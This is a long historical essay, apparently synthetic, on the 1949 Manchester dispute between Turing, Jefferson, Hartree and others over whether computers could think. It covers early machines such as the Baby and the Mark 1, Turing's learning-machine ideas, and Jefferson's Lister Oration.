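# The Manchester quarrel of 1949 over thinking machines and Turing's 1951 predictions of machine control

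## The people, the machine and the question at Manchester in 1949

The Manchester quarrel of 1949 was a dispute over whether the new electronic computers could ever think. It began on 9 June 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson, Professor of Neurosurgery at Manchester University, argued in a public lecture in London that no machine could have a mind. Alan Turing, a mathematician at the same university, answered him in *The Times*, and that autumn the two men debated the question with philosophers, mathematicians and physiologists at a seminar in Manchester. In two talks of 1951 Turing went further, saying that machines might come to outthink people, who would then have to expect the machines to take control. It is not clear that the quarrel shaped these remarks. Turing had already told an audience in February 1947 that he wanted a machine able to learn from experience, and the historian Gonçalves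 (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, finds the argument of the 1951 talks in Turing's papers from every year since 1947.

### One machine for every job

Turing's confidence rested on mathematics he had worked out in 1936, before any electronic computer existed. He imagined a device with an endless tape, divided into squares, and a scanner that looks at one square at a time. The scanner can print a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, and switch between a small number of internal states. A table of instructions fixes what it does in each case. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, describe one of Turing's own examples, which has four states, *a* to *d*, and starts with a blank tape. In state *a* the scanner prints 0, moves right and goes into *b*. In *b* it only moves right and goes into *c*. In *c* it prints 1, moves right and goes into *d*, and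 in *d* it moves right and returns to *a*. The device therefore prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, with a blank square between digits. Turing argued that a device of this kind, given the right table, can do whatever a clerk can do by rote.

So far each job needs its own table, and therefore its own machine. But a table is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a single fixed table that lets one machine, the universal machine, read any other machine's table off the tape and do what that machine would have done. He also proved that no machine of this kind, including the universal one, can answer certain well-defined questions. This limit is closely related to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, on which one of Turing's Manchester critics would base an argument.

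A stored-program computer is the same idea in electronics. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1944, and the American ENIAC of 1945 kept no program in memory. Operators gave them a new task by re-routing cables and resetting switches, which on ENIAC could take days. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same changeable memory as its data, so operators can give it a new task by changing only what is in memory. A program can therefore also alter its own instructions as it runs. This mattered a great deal to Turing, who in the 1947 lecture named it as the mechanism by which a machine might learn.

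Turing therefore never had to defend any particular computer. If some machine with a finite number of states could do what a brain does when it thinks, then a universal machine with enough memory and the right program could do it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that his later case depends on that step. His case also assumes that some finite-state machine can do what a thinking brain does, a large assumption that his critics attacked.

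### What the Manchester computer could do

The machine began as a test rig for a memory. F. C. Williams, a radar engineer, had found a way to store binary digits as spots of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaks away in about a second, so his circuits repeatedly read every spot and wrote it back. By December 1947 a six-inch tube could hold 2,048 digits. To test whether such a store would work at full electronic speed, Williams and his assistant Tom Kilburn built a small computer around one, which people soon called the Baby.

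According to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Small Scale Experimental Machine*, the Baby had a main store of 32 lines with 32 digits each, or 1,024 bits. The store had to hold both the program and its numbers, in a space that would fit about 200 letters in the teleprinter code of the day. The machine had seven instructions. On 21 June 1948 it became the first stored-program electronic computer to run a program. Kilburn's program searched for the highest factor of a number, and within days he had it working on 2<sup>18</sup> (262,144). The run took 52 minutes and about 2.1 million instructions to find the answer, 131,072, which is half the starting number.

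By April 1949 a larger team had turned the Baby into a prototype that other departments could use. The University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1* describes an electronic store of four pages, each with 32 lines of 40 digits, for a total of 5,120 bits. A magnetic drum held anything that did not fit, and an operator had to stop the program to move data between the two. Users set digits by hand on a simple keyboard and read their results off a screen, since the paper tape and teleprinter came only later that year. In June, newspapers called this machine a "mechanical brain". On the night of 16 June, a week after Jefferson's lecture, it ran for nine hours without an error.

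Turing's own description is less flattering still. In *The Pilot Machine*, an appendix to Turing's programming manual for the machine that replaced it, he put an ordinary instruction at 1.8 milliseconds, so roughly 550 in a second, and an average multiplication at twelve times as long. There was very little time for full-scale problems, and users attempted only three:

- They tested Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2<sup>p</sup> − 1, to see which were prime. The program confirmed the primes that mathematicians already knew and found no new ones for values of *p* between 257 and 354. The next one, 2<sup>521</sup> − 1, was out of its range.
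- In 1950 Turing checked a narrow stretch of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the prime numbers and then unproved.
- They traced rays of light through a system of lenses.

The machine had frequent faults. Errors in writing to the drum had such bad effects that programmers almost never let the machine write to it automatically. The storage tubes and the multiplier also failed. Turing complained that the machine all too often went out of control and consumed a whole input tape.

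In 1950 Turing proposed the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. He guessed that a computer would need about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to play it well (reprinted in Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). That is nearly 200,000 times the electronic store of the 1949 prototype, and some 8,000 times what the drum held at its fullest, if the university's figure of 47 tracks is right (Turing remembered no more than 30). So nobody in the quarrel was arguing about a machine that existed. Turing had no machine that supported his opinion, but a sceptic did not prove much by pointing this out, because Turing's question, as he put it in 1950, was whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well.

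### The people

Turing (1912–1954) arrived in September 1948, aged 36. He had spent the war breaking German ciphers, which he could not discuss, and had then designed a stored-program computer for the National Physical Laboratory near London. He resigned when he gave up hope that the laboratory would build it. At Manchester he was a Reader in Mathematics, the British rank just below professor, and also "Deputy Director of the Royal Society Computing Machine Laboratory". The second title was grander than the job. The University of Manchester's *The Mathematics Department and the Mark 1* points out that the laboratory was the room the Baby occupied and that there was no known director. By this time Turing held that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain, and he enjoyed calling this view a heresy.

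Max Newman, the Fielden Professor of Pure Mathematics, had brought Turing to Manchester. Newman's Cambridge lectures of 1935 had started Turing on the work that led to the universal machine, and during the war Newman ran the section that used Colossus. In 1946 he obtained a Royal Society grant of £20,000, plus £3,000 a year for salaries, for a calculating machine laboratory. He wanted to use the computer for pure mathematics. He took Turing's side in the quarrel, but was more guarded. Rough notes of the October seminar survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. According to these notes, Newman said that logic could not settle the problem of mind and machine and that people would have to investigate it by experiment.

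Williams held the university's chair of electro-technics from December 1946 and had no stake in the philosophical question. Anderson (2007), in *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?*, quotes his recollection that Newman took "all of half an hour" to explain how a computer works, after which the engineers went away and decided to build one. In *The World's First Working Universal Turing Machine*, part of the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges quotes a 1976 interview in which Williams said, "I never have been interested in computing." He was interested in computers instead, and added that they existed to help with mathematics, most of which would be better not done.

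Jefferson (1886–1961) was 26 years older than Turing and had been a Fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, since 1947. He told the seminar he would grant that breathing is mechanical, but not that the mind is. He also thought that the idea of "thinking like machines" served harmful political dogmas and weakened religious belief. He still had a high regard for Turing. After Turing died, Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother that her son had been "a sort of scientific Shelley", a reference to the radical Romantic poet.

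Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a Hungarian-born chemist who left Germany for England in 1933. In 1948 he took up a new chair of social studies at Manchester, and by then his main interest was philosophy. He held that one can write down a machine's rules completely but never a mind's, and so he called the mind unspecifiable. Jefferson objected that the machine lacked nerves, hormones and feeling, whereas Polanyi's objection would have stood even if engineers had supplied all three.

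Dorothy Emmet, the Professor of Philosophy and a scholar of the metaphysician Alfred North Whitehead, brought these people together. Swinton (2019), in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, credits her with the October seminar, while Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, says she and Polanyi invited the guests together. In the discussion, she said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious.

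J. Z. Young, a zoologist and neurophysiologist who was professor of anatomy at University College London, brought evidence from real brains to the seminar. He said that after surgery on one centre of its brain, an octopus could remember a simple trick for five or six minutes instead of eight to ten days. He did not really take a side. No one in his field knew just what to measure, and he hoped that talking to the computer people would help him ask better questions.

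Turing was thus a Reader arguing with professors, which Gonçalves considers significant. Jefferson, Polanyi and the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree, an earlier critic, were all Fellows of the Royal Society and held more senior posts than Turing, who was not elected until March 1951. Gonçalves sees them as trying to set boundaries to Turing's views. The difference in rank probably explains little, though, since Newman, the senior mathematician present, mostly sided with Turing, the philosophers invited him to speak, and Jefferson had him to dinner.

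Turing's isolation inside the laboratory may matter more. Thinking machines were "in no way the official purpose" of the laboratory, Hodges writes in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, and neither Newman nor Williams would have described the work that way. Newman was interested in pure mathematics, and the government wanted computing power for the atomic bomb. In October 1948 the government asked the engineering firm Ferranti to manufacture a machine to Williams's specification. When Turing told *The Times* that the research would find out how far a machine could think for itself, he was announcing his own programme.

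### The order of events

Most of these dates come from Gonçalves, who has worked through the archives.

- 7 November 1946: *The Times* prints a letter from Hartree against the name "electronic brain".
- 20 February 1947: Turing lectures to the London Mathematical Society and speaks of machines that learn.
- 21 June 1948: the Baby runs its first program.
- Summer 1948: Turing writes a report, "Intelligent Machinery", for the National Physical Laboratory.
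- September 1948: Turing takes up his post at Manchester.
- April 1949: the enlarged prototype opens to other users.
- 9 June 1949: Jefferson gives the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons in London.
- 10 and 11 June 1949: *The Times* reports the lecture, then prints Turing's reply.
- 14 June 1949: *The Times* prints a Catholic priest's letter that brings up Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a novel of 1872 about machines overtaking people.
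- 25 June 1949: the *British Medical Journal* publishes the oration, with an editorial.
- 27 October 1949: the Manchester seminar meets in the Philosophy Department.
- December 1949: Turing, Jefferson, Polanyi, Newman, Williams and Young argue again, a few days before Christmas.
- October 1950: the philosophical journal *Mind* publishes Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).
- 15 May 1951: the BBC broadcasts Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?".
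- About 1951: Turing reads "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" to the '51 Society in Manchester. The catalogue entry in the Turing Archive, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, has only "c. 1951", so the lecture may have come before the broadcast or after it.
- January 1952: the BBC airs a discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, on the 14th and again on the 23rd. Gonçalves elsewhere gives the 15th.

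## The argument over "electronic brains", 1946 to 1948

British newspapers were arguing about thinking machines by the autumn of 1946, before anyone had built a stored-program computer and more than two and a half years before Jefferson's lecture. Turing's statements from then and the next two years provide a baseline for judging the quarrel's influence on him, because ideas he had written down by the summer of 1948 cannot have come from it.

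### The press dispute of autumn 1946

On 31 October 1946 Admiral Lord Mountbatten gave a speech as president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, which *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes at length. He announced an "electronic brain" that would take in information about the machinery under its control and supply an "intelligent – I repeat, intelligent – link" between that information and the action needed. He said engineers were designing machines to exercise "those hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgment", and that one of them could play "a rather mediocre game of chess". By 4 November the speech had reached New Zealand, where the newspaper *Press*, in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), wrote that scientists faced "a revolution of the mind".

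Some of this probably came from Turing, who was then designing the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) at the National Physical Laboratory. In his design report of late 1945, quoted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), he wrote that the machine could fairly easily play "a rather bad game" of chess. He added that it might "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and might then play very well. Mountbatten had named only the American ENIAC. But on 13 November Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to *The Times* that Mountbatten had been "fully informed" about the ACE, had left it out at the laboratory's request, and had described its capacities "correctly in every respect".

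Darwin had already announced the project in a BBC talk on 9 November. He said that Turing, in his paper on the universal machine, had worked out how far one could imagine a machine "which would imitate the processes of thought", and that the British computer would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones. Jones (2016) notes in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* that Darwin's example was modest. The machine could do one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it was not.

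On 7 November, *The Times* published a letter against the phrase "electronic brain" by Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge. He objected to what the public would conclude from the name, not to the computers themselves. According to Carpenter and Doran (2014), he had supported Turing's design before the laboratory's executive committee in March 1946. He had also recommended the Royal Society grant for Newman's laboratory at Manchester, which Darwin opposed.

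On the same day the *Daily Telegraph* ran interviews with both men under the headline "'ACE' will speed jet flying". Hartree said the machine's implications were too vast for anyone to conceive how they would affect civilisation, but he seems to have meant the effects of very fast calculation. He said its operator would always have to put in "a great deal of thought", and he rejected any notion that the machine could ever be a complete substitute for the human brain. He also said that the fashion of the past twenty years for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism".

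The *Telegraph* printed only that one sentence on the subject, so we have to guess at Hartree's reasoning. He presumably thought that people who expect machines to do their thinking will come to think less of human reason, and in 1946 everyone could remember where contempt for reason had led. Even if he was right that belief in thinking machines was dangerous, the belief could still be true. The worry also fits Turing badly, since he had not disparaged reason and valued it enough to want to build a machine that could reason. Gonçalves finds no sign that Turing paid attention to the remark.

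Turing told the *Telegraph* that "possibly in 30 years" it might be as easy to put a question to the machine as to a man. Two days later the *Surrey Comet*, a local paper, asked him about Mountbatten's claim that the machine would play an average game of chess. Turing said that was looking far into the future. The reporter objected that chess needs judgment as well as memory. Turing agreed that this was a matter for the philosopher rather than the scientist, but added that it was a question "we may be able to settle experimentally in about 100 years time".

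Turing's forecasts of 30 and 100 years answered different questions. The 30 years in the *Telegraph* were for a machine that people could consult easily, which need not have a mind. The 100 years were for finding out whether a machine can exercise judgment. Gonçalves instead treats the 100 years as the *Telegraph* forecast pushed back. Both figures reach us through reporters.

### Hartree's thesis and Lady Lovelace

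Hartree gave his reasons at more length in *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, whose preface he dated May 1949. In a passage that Gonçalves reprints, he wrote that the name "electronic brain" would suggest to the layman that such equipment could "think for itself", which it could not do. The designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine could only follow their instructions exactly, even where the instructions involved "judgment".

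He used "judgment" to mean the ability that Darwin had described on the radio. Hartree had conceded in a BBC talk on 11 December 1946 that a machine which tests a number, and chooses its next step by the result, has "a limited amount of judgement". But the programmer must specify in advance what the machine will do in either case, so it only appears to decide for itself. Hartree and Darwin therefore agreed about what the circuits would do, but not about whether "brain" was a fair name for the machine.

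Turing later called this "Lady Lovelace's objection", after Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation, with long notes of her own, of "Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage" (Misa 2022, *Comment on "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"*). The engine was a general-purpose mechanical computer, which Babbage never completed. Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree wrote in 1949 that he had found this passage after his protest in *The Times*, so he did not get his thesis from her. He quoted it because she had made the same point "firmly and concisely" a century earlier.

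The thesis combines claims of very different strength. Nobody disputed that a computer carries out its instructions. Hartree inferred that people must therefore do all the thinking in advance, which is a much stronger claim because it assumes that whoever writes the instructions can foresee their results. His remark to the *Telegraph* about a complete substitute for the brain was stronger still, and by 1949 he had drawn back from it. In the book he allowed that engineers might one day build equipment that could think for itself, or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning, and he called this "a stimulating and exciting question". He maintained only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this ability.

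Hartree and Turing disagreed over a narrower question than the newspaper reports suggest. Hartree supposed that a machine able to learn would be a new kind of equipment. Turing thought that the ACE, as designed, could learn if it had enough memory and the right program, because a universal machine can imitate any other machine, including one that learns.

### Turing's answer: a machine that learns

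Turing made this point in a letter to W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who was planning to build a machine that would adapt its behaviour. He wrote that in working on the ACE he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing. People would at first use the machine in an "entirely disciplined manner", and it would then have nothing that could be called originality, but its construction did not require them to keep using it that way. The machine could vary its behaviour and keep or discard each variation, as Ashby had proposed, and Turing had been hoping to make it do so. He advised Ashby to run his experiments as programs on the ACE instead of building a special machine, but Ashby went ahead and built one.

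The date of this letter matters because Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's papers before the interviews of November 1946, and suggests that Hartree's objection helped push him towards it. The website ashby.info, which covers Ashby's work, dates the letter to that same month. Copeland says only that Turing probably wrote it in 1946, and certainly before October 1947. Even if it dates from November 1946, the letter is weak evidence for Hartree's influence. Turing was replying to a proposal of Ashby's, and said he had already been hoping to do the same thing. Hartree's objection may have shown Turing an argument that machine learning could answer, but there is little evidence that it gave him the idea.

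On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Copeland, who prints the text from Turing's typescript, knows of no earlier public lecture that mentioned computer intelligence. Most of the lecture is about engineering, and about a quarter covers memory. Turing estimated that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 "computers", a word that then still meant people who calculated for a living. Towards the end he said that the people working with the machine would divide into its masters and its servants. The masters would plan its instruction tables, now called programs, and the servants would feed it cards, repair it and collect its data.

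Turing said that the calculator would in time "take over the functions both of masters and of servants". Mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device could read data directly from a curve, replacing the girls who read off the values and punched them on cards. The masters were also "liable to get replaced", because once any technique became stereotyped, someone could write instructions for the computer to carry it out alone.

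Turing expected the masters to resist. They might not want to lose their jobs to the machine, and would then "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and offer excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called such a reaction "a very real danger". The passage is partly a joke against his own profession, because the masters of the ACE were then Turing and a few colleagues. It is also the earliest version of a theme he kept returning to, that clever people have a private interest in denying that machines can be clever. He predicted in 1947 that machines would take over jobs, but did not mention their governing anyone.

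He then took up the objection that computing machines "can only carry out the processes that they are instructed to do". He named nobody, but this is Hartree's thesis almost to the word. Turing granted it. If a machine does anything other than what its instructions lay down, it has simply made a mistake. He granted as well that people at first intended "to treat them as slaves", giving them only jobs worked out in such detail that the user always understood, in principle, what was going on. Every machine up to then had worked like that. He asked whether people must always use machines in this way, and argued that they need not:

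1. Someone gives a machine an initial set of instruction tables which can, on occasion and for good reason, change those same tables.
2. After the machine has run for some time, its instructions have changed "out of all recognition".
3. It is still doing worthwhile calculations. Perhaps it gets the kind of results its makers first wanted, but much more efficiently.
4. Its makers then have to admit that they did not foresee its progress when they put in the original instructions.

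Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work. He said that one is then obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

This is a good answer to Hartree's inference, because the machine obeys its instructions throughout even though nobody has done all the thinking beforehand. It is a weaker argument for intelligence, since a faulty program also does things that its author did not foresee. The case for intelligence therefore depends almost entirely on the third step, where somebody has to judge that the changed machine is still doing good work. Turing said that the machine must have contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards, and he recommended chess because an opponent's moves provide this contact automatically.

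For the same reason, Turing was not much impressed by a machine that merely won at chess. He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience". He said it would probably be quite easy to write tables that would let the ACE beat an average player, and the American engineer Claude Shannon had told him of winning games by rule of thumb. Yet three months earlier Turing had told the *Surrey Comet* that a machine playing an average game of chess was far in the future. He may have changed his mind, or he may have spoken more freely to mathematicians than to reporters.

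Turing did not claim to have built any of this. He said that a machine's ability to alter its own instructions "of course does not get us very far". He put the memory of the brain at about ten thousand million binary digits and hoped for real progress with a few million, at least in a limited field such as chess. In 1948 he put the memory of the proposed ACE at 60,000 digits. He closed with a plea for "fair play" for machines, in which he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. This was an early reply to an argument from Gödel that Polanyi would later press.

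It is uncertain how much of this reached Hartree. He took notes at two of Turing's lectures on the design of the ACE in January 1947 (a copy is in the Turing Archive, *AMT/B/2*), so he was following Turing's plans closely. Gonçalves reads Hartree's 1949 remarks on learning as a response to the February lecture. They may be, but the lecture was not published until 1986, and Hartree could have met the idea of a learning machine elsewhere.

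### The 1948 report: rivals, Prometheus and chess

By July 1947 Turing wanted time for theoretical work. In a letter that Gonçalves quotes, Darwin explained that the ACE was planned for work equivalent to that of the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing wanted to see what a machine could do for the higher parts and whether one could "learn by experience". The laboratory let him spend a year at Cambridge, which led to the report "Intelligent Machinery", written in the summer of 1948.

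Turing began "Intelligent Machinery" with reasons why people assume, usually without argument, that machinery cannot show intelligent behaviour. The first was an "unwillingness to admit the possibility that mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power". He wrote that intellectual people felt this as much as others did, and that "they have more to lose". He added that everyone who admitted the possibility agreed it would be very disagreeable if it happened. He compared it with the possibility of another animal species superseding us, which he called "almost as disagreeable and its theoretical possibility is indisputable".

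Objection (b) was a religious belief that any attempt to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, so the objection is that the builders would be taking a power that belongs to God.

Turing called both objections "purely emotional" and said that they did not really need refuting. He thought argument was unlikely to win over anyone who held them, though "the actual production of the machines would probably have some effect". He wrote that we are bound to feel "rather uneasy about the whole project" so far as these arguments influence us. He also thought we could not wholly ignore them, because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical".

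This is a fair reply to people who say that thinking machines are impossible. Disliking a prospect is no evidence that it cannot happen, and the comparison with another species makes the point well, since nobody thinks evolution must avoid outcomes we dislike. But objection (b) is about whether people ought to make the attempt, and calling it emotional does not answer it. Objection (a) can also become a worry about whether to proceed, once someone grants that the machines are possible. Turing had reported that everyone who granted this thought the prospect disagreeable, but in 1948 he took the matter no further. He kept both objections, reworded, in his 1950 paper.

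The report lists three further objections:

- (c) People had seen only very limited machinery, at least until about 1940, and concluded that machines must be repetitive. Turing answered that the ENIAC could already go through immense numbers of operations without repeating itself.
- (d) Gödel's theorem and related results set limits to what any machine can prove. Turing's answer was again that intelligence does not require infallibility.
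- (e) Any intelligence in a machine is only a reflection of its creator's. This is close to Hartree's thesis, and Turing brought back the pupil. A teacher is pleased when a pupil makes a discovery, but does not claim the discovery unless he had actually communicated it.

Turing also tried to show how a machine might be taught. He supposed that a child's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, starts as an "unorganised machine" and that training organises it. He imagined a simple machine with a table of what to do in each of a numbered set of situations, with many of the entries left blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it chooses an action at random and records it provisionally. A teacher can then send a "pain" signal, which cancels all the provisional entries, or a "pleasure" signal, which makes them permanent.

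Working by hand, Turing gave one of these machines an extra memory and trained it into a universal machine. He found the method "perhaps a little disappointing". He had first run the machine for a long time under continuous pain signals, watching thousands of steps until he could reconstruct its table. Then he worked out which entries he wanted and used pain and pleasure signals to set them. He admitted that children do not learn this way. Hartree's objection also still applied, because the teacher had planned the whole result beforehand. Turing hoped to try better methods once he had an electronic computer.

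Turing thought the surest way to make a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let it "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. He rejected this as slow, impracticable and a serious danger to the ordinary citizen. He preferred a brain more or less without a body, and listed five fields for it to practise on: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Learning languages would be the most impressive, he thought, because it was "the most human". But it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible, while chess needed very little contact with the outside world.

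The report ends with a chess experiment. Turing wrote that whether we call something intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are not tempted to see intelligence in it, so one person may find it intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. This partly explains Hartree's confidence, since a programmer is the person most likely to know the rules.

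The experiment needs three people and a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing chess moves that a person works through by hand. A and C are rather poor chess players. B, who operates the paper machine, should be both a mathematician and a chess player. C sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another, who is either A, or B working through the rules. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He said he had done a less ideal form of the experiment, but he gave no results.

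This was the first version of the imitation game, without any conversation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing was happy with chess as a first test until Jefferson and Polanyi demanded a mastery of human language. The 1948 report supports the part about chess. But it also shows that Turing had already ranked language above chess as the more human test, a year before the quarrel, and had put it aside because he thought it impracticable.

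## Jefferson's case against mechanical minds, June 1949

Jefferson gave "The Mind of Mechanical Man" on 9 June 1949 at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, in London. It was the Lister Oration, which went with the college's Lister Medal, a prize for contributions to surgical science that Jefferson had been awarded for 1948. The published text of the 1952 BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, gives the correct location, but some websites wrongly place the lecture in Manchester, where Jefferson worked. O'Reilly calls it "Manchester University's Lister Oration", and *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain* marks it on a map of Manchester. The *British Medical Journal* printed the oration over six pages on 25 June.

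### Where Jefferson got his picture of the machines

Jefferson acknowledged two sources for what he knew about computers: Williams, whose team had built the Manchester machine, and *Cybernetics*, an October 1948 book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject. Jefferson called the book "entertaining", though Gonçalves doubts that he meant this entirely as praise.

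Wiener had met Turing in the spring of 1947 and drew on Turing's 1936 paper. He argued that the logic of the machine resembles human logic and can therefore shed light on it, and he thought machines could have "the ability to learn". A reviewer in the American *Saturday Review*, under the title "Devaluing the human brain", found the implications of Wiener's book "tremendous, even terrifying". Jefferson wanted to resist such claims. He did not mention Turing, but he may well have known of him, since Wiener cited Turing several times.

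Williams would have given Jefferson a much more sober account. Geoff Tootill, an engineer who worked on the Baby, later told Copeland that he, Williams and Kilburn disliked even the word "memory", because it encouraged the idea of "machines that think". Jefferson was careful to say that most computer builders claimed only an analogy with the brain, and that Williams did not claim even that. He had no quarrel with the engineers, but he saw a "grave danger" that less well-informed people would go to "great lengths of fantasy". He had apparently learnt about the computer from Williams, who cared about circuits, and not from Turing or Newman, which may be why none of the well-known passages of the oration deals with the universal machine, on which Turing's whole case rested.

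Jefferson opened by saying that people always want to know more than science has found out, and that the best example was their wish to understand completely how the brain, "so finite", is related to the mind, "so amorphous and elusive". He complained that "the physicists and mathematicians" were pushing him and his audience, "gently not roughly", into accepting a great likeness between electronic machines and the nervous system. He thought this field belonged to physicians.

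This proves little by itself, because a mathematician can be right about the brain. Jefferson was also outside his field, a surgeon lecturing on computers with the help of one colleague and one book. Still, anyone comparing brains with machines ought to know both, and in 1949 the people making the comparison generally knew far more about the machines. An online bibliography of medical history, in its entry for *The mind of mechanical man*, quotes a 1960 postscript in which Jefferson called the paper "a protest against jumping to conclusions". That describes the physiological parts of the oration well, but Jefferson also jumped to some conclusions himself.

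### Descartes, the parrot and the speech areas

Jefferson drew his first main argument from the French philosopher René Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, Descartes gave two ways to tell a real person from a machine built to look and act like one. The machine would not be able to put words together to answer whatever people said to it, and even if it did some things as well as people or better, it would fail at others. He said animals failed in the same ways. Jefferson thought this a basic point and illustrated it with the parrot, which repeated only a fragment of what it was taught and "never used words to express its own thoughts".

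Descartes's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A mechanism needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular thing it does.
2. Life presents far too many different situations for any machine to have, in practice, an arrangement for each.
3. People nevertheless cope with all of them, in speech and in action.
4. They must therefore have something that no mechanism has, a reason that works in every situation. Descartes placed it in an immaterial soul.

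Gonçalves stresses that Descartes thought a talking machine impossible in practice, so his claim is empirical and an actual machine could refute it. He also points out that Turing's work bears directly on the claim. The universal machine does any number of different jobs with the same parts, so step 1 is false. This did not show that a machine could hold a conversation, because somebody would still have to find the right program, and in 1949 nobody knew how. But after 1936 an opponent of thinking machines needed a better reason than Descartes's.

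Jefferson returned to speech near the end of the oration. He granted that much of what goes on in our heads is wordless, but said we need words for conceptual thinking as well as for expressing it. He said speech brought "the sudden and mysterious leap from the highest animal to man". Descartes had located the soul's main seat in the pineal gland, a small body deep in the brain. Jefferson said Descartes should have put it, along with the highest intellectual faculties, in the speech areas of the dominant hemisphere, which in most people is the left half of the brain.

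The correction is attractive, especially from a brain surgeon, but it makes Jefferson's position harder to defend. If the highest faculties belong to a region of tissue, then matter arranged in the right way can speak and reason. Jefferson could not exclude machines for lacking a soul, as Descartes had, so he had to find something in living tissue that an engineer could not supply. He proposed the body's hormones and the chemistry of the nerve cell.

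### A disappointing mate

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, was known for small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Jefferson wrote that Walter had "ingeniously proposed" them. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* says Walter designed and built them in 1949, so Jefferson may not have seen one. Jefferson described a toy that would show by its movements that it disliked bright light, cold and damp, and that would seem frightened by loud noises. He thought that in good conditions a skilled demonstrator might get credulous people to exclaim that this was indeed a tortoise, but that another tortoise "would quickly find it a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

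The real machines were simpler than the one Jefferson imagined. The Science Museum's *Tortoises and Turing* describes them as having just two senses. They moved toward light and backed away from anything they touched. When Walter put two together, each moved toward the other's lamp until they bumped, then both backed off and began again. People found this surprisingly lifelike and very funny, but it bore little resemblance to courtship, so Jefferson was right about these particular machines.

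The joke also makes a serious point about evidence. An imitation that satisfies a casual human onlooker may not satisfy a judge who knows the real thing from the inside and wants more from it. Turing had written something similar in 1948, when he said that whether we call a thing intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. Jefferson was predicting that the toy's behaviour would give it away. Anyone can check this by watching the second tortoise, and if it accepted the toy, the objection would fail.

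Jefferson used hormones to explain why such toys fall short. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, he said that nobody could explain animals or people "by studying nervous mechanics in isolation", because hormones complicate them and emotion affects their thought. He added that sex hormones "introduce peculiarities of behaviour often as inexplicable as they are impressive". An animal with much the same nerves will want and do different things as its hormones change, so a machine that copied only the brain's wiring would leave out a good part of what makes the animal act.

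This was a fair criticism of the cybernetic picture, and of Turing, who in 1948 had preferred to work on a brain more or less without a body, but it is less clear how much it rules out. Gonçalves reads Jefferson as holding that sex hormones cause the typical behaviour of men and women, and that a machine without them could not imitate it. He thinks Turing put a man and a woman into the imitation game partly in reply. The claim about imitation goes a little beyond the quoted sentences, which are about what produces odd behaviour in animals and leave open whether something else could produce the same behaviour. For example, a program could store a number that rises and falls and affects the program's choices, and Turing's 1948 machine already had pain and pleasure signals that changed what it did next. Jefferson would have replied that such a number is not a feeling, which is the separate objection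 he made with the sonnet.

### The nerve impulse

The likeness between brains and computers depended a good deal on the fact that a nerve fibre either fires or does not, much as a binary digit is either 1 or 0. Turing had been fairly careful about this in his 1948 report. Gonçalves quotes him as writing that the brain is probably a continuous machine, one whose states shade into each other, but that it "is very similar to much discrete machinery", which moves in separate steps.

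Jefferson answered that the nerve impulse is chemical as well as electrical, and that it depends on physical quantities that vary continuously. He was right about the physiology, and it is a good reason not to infer that a brain works like a computer just because both use pulses.

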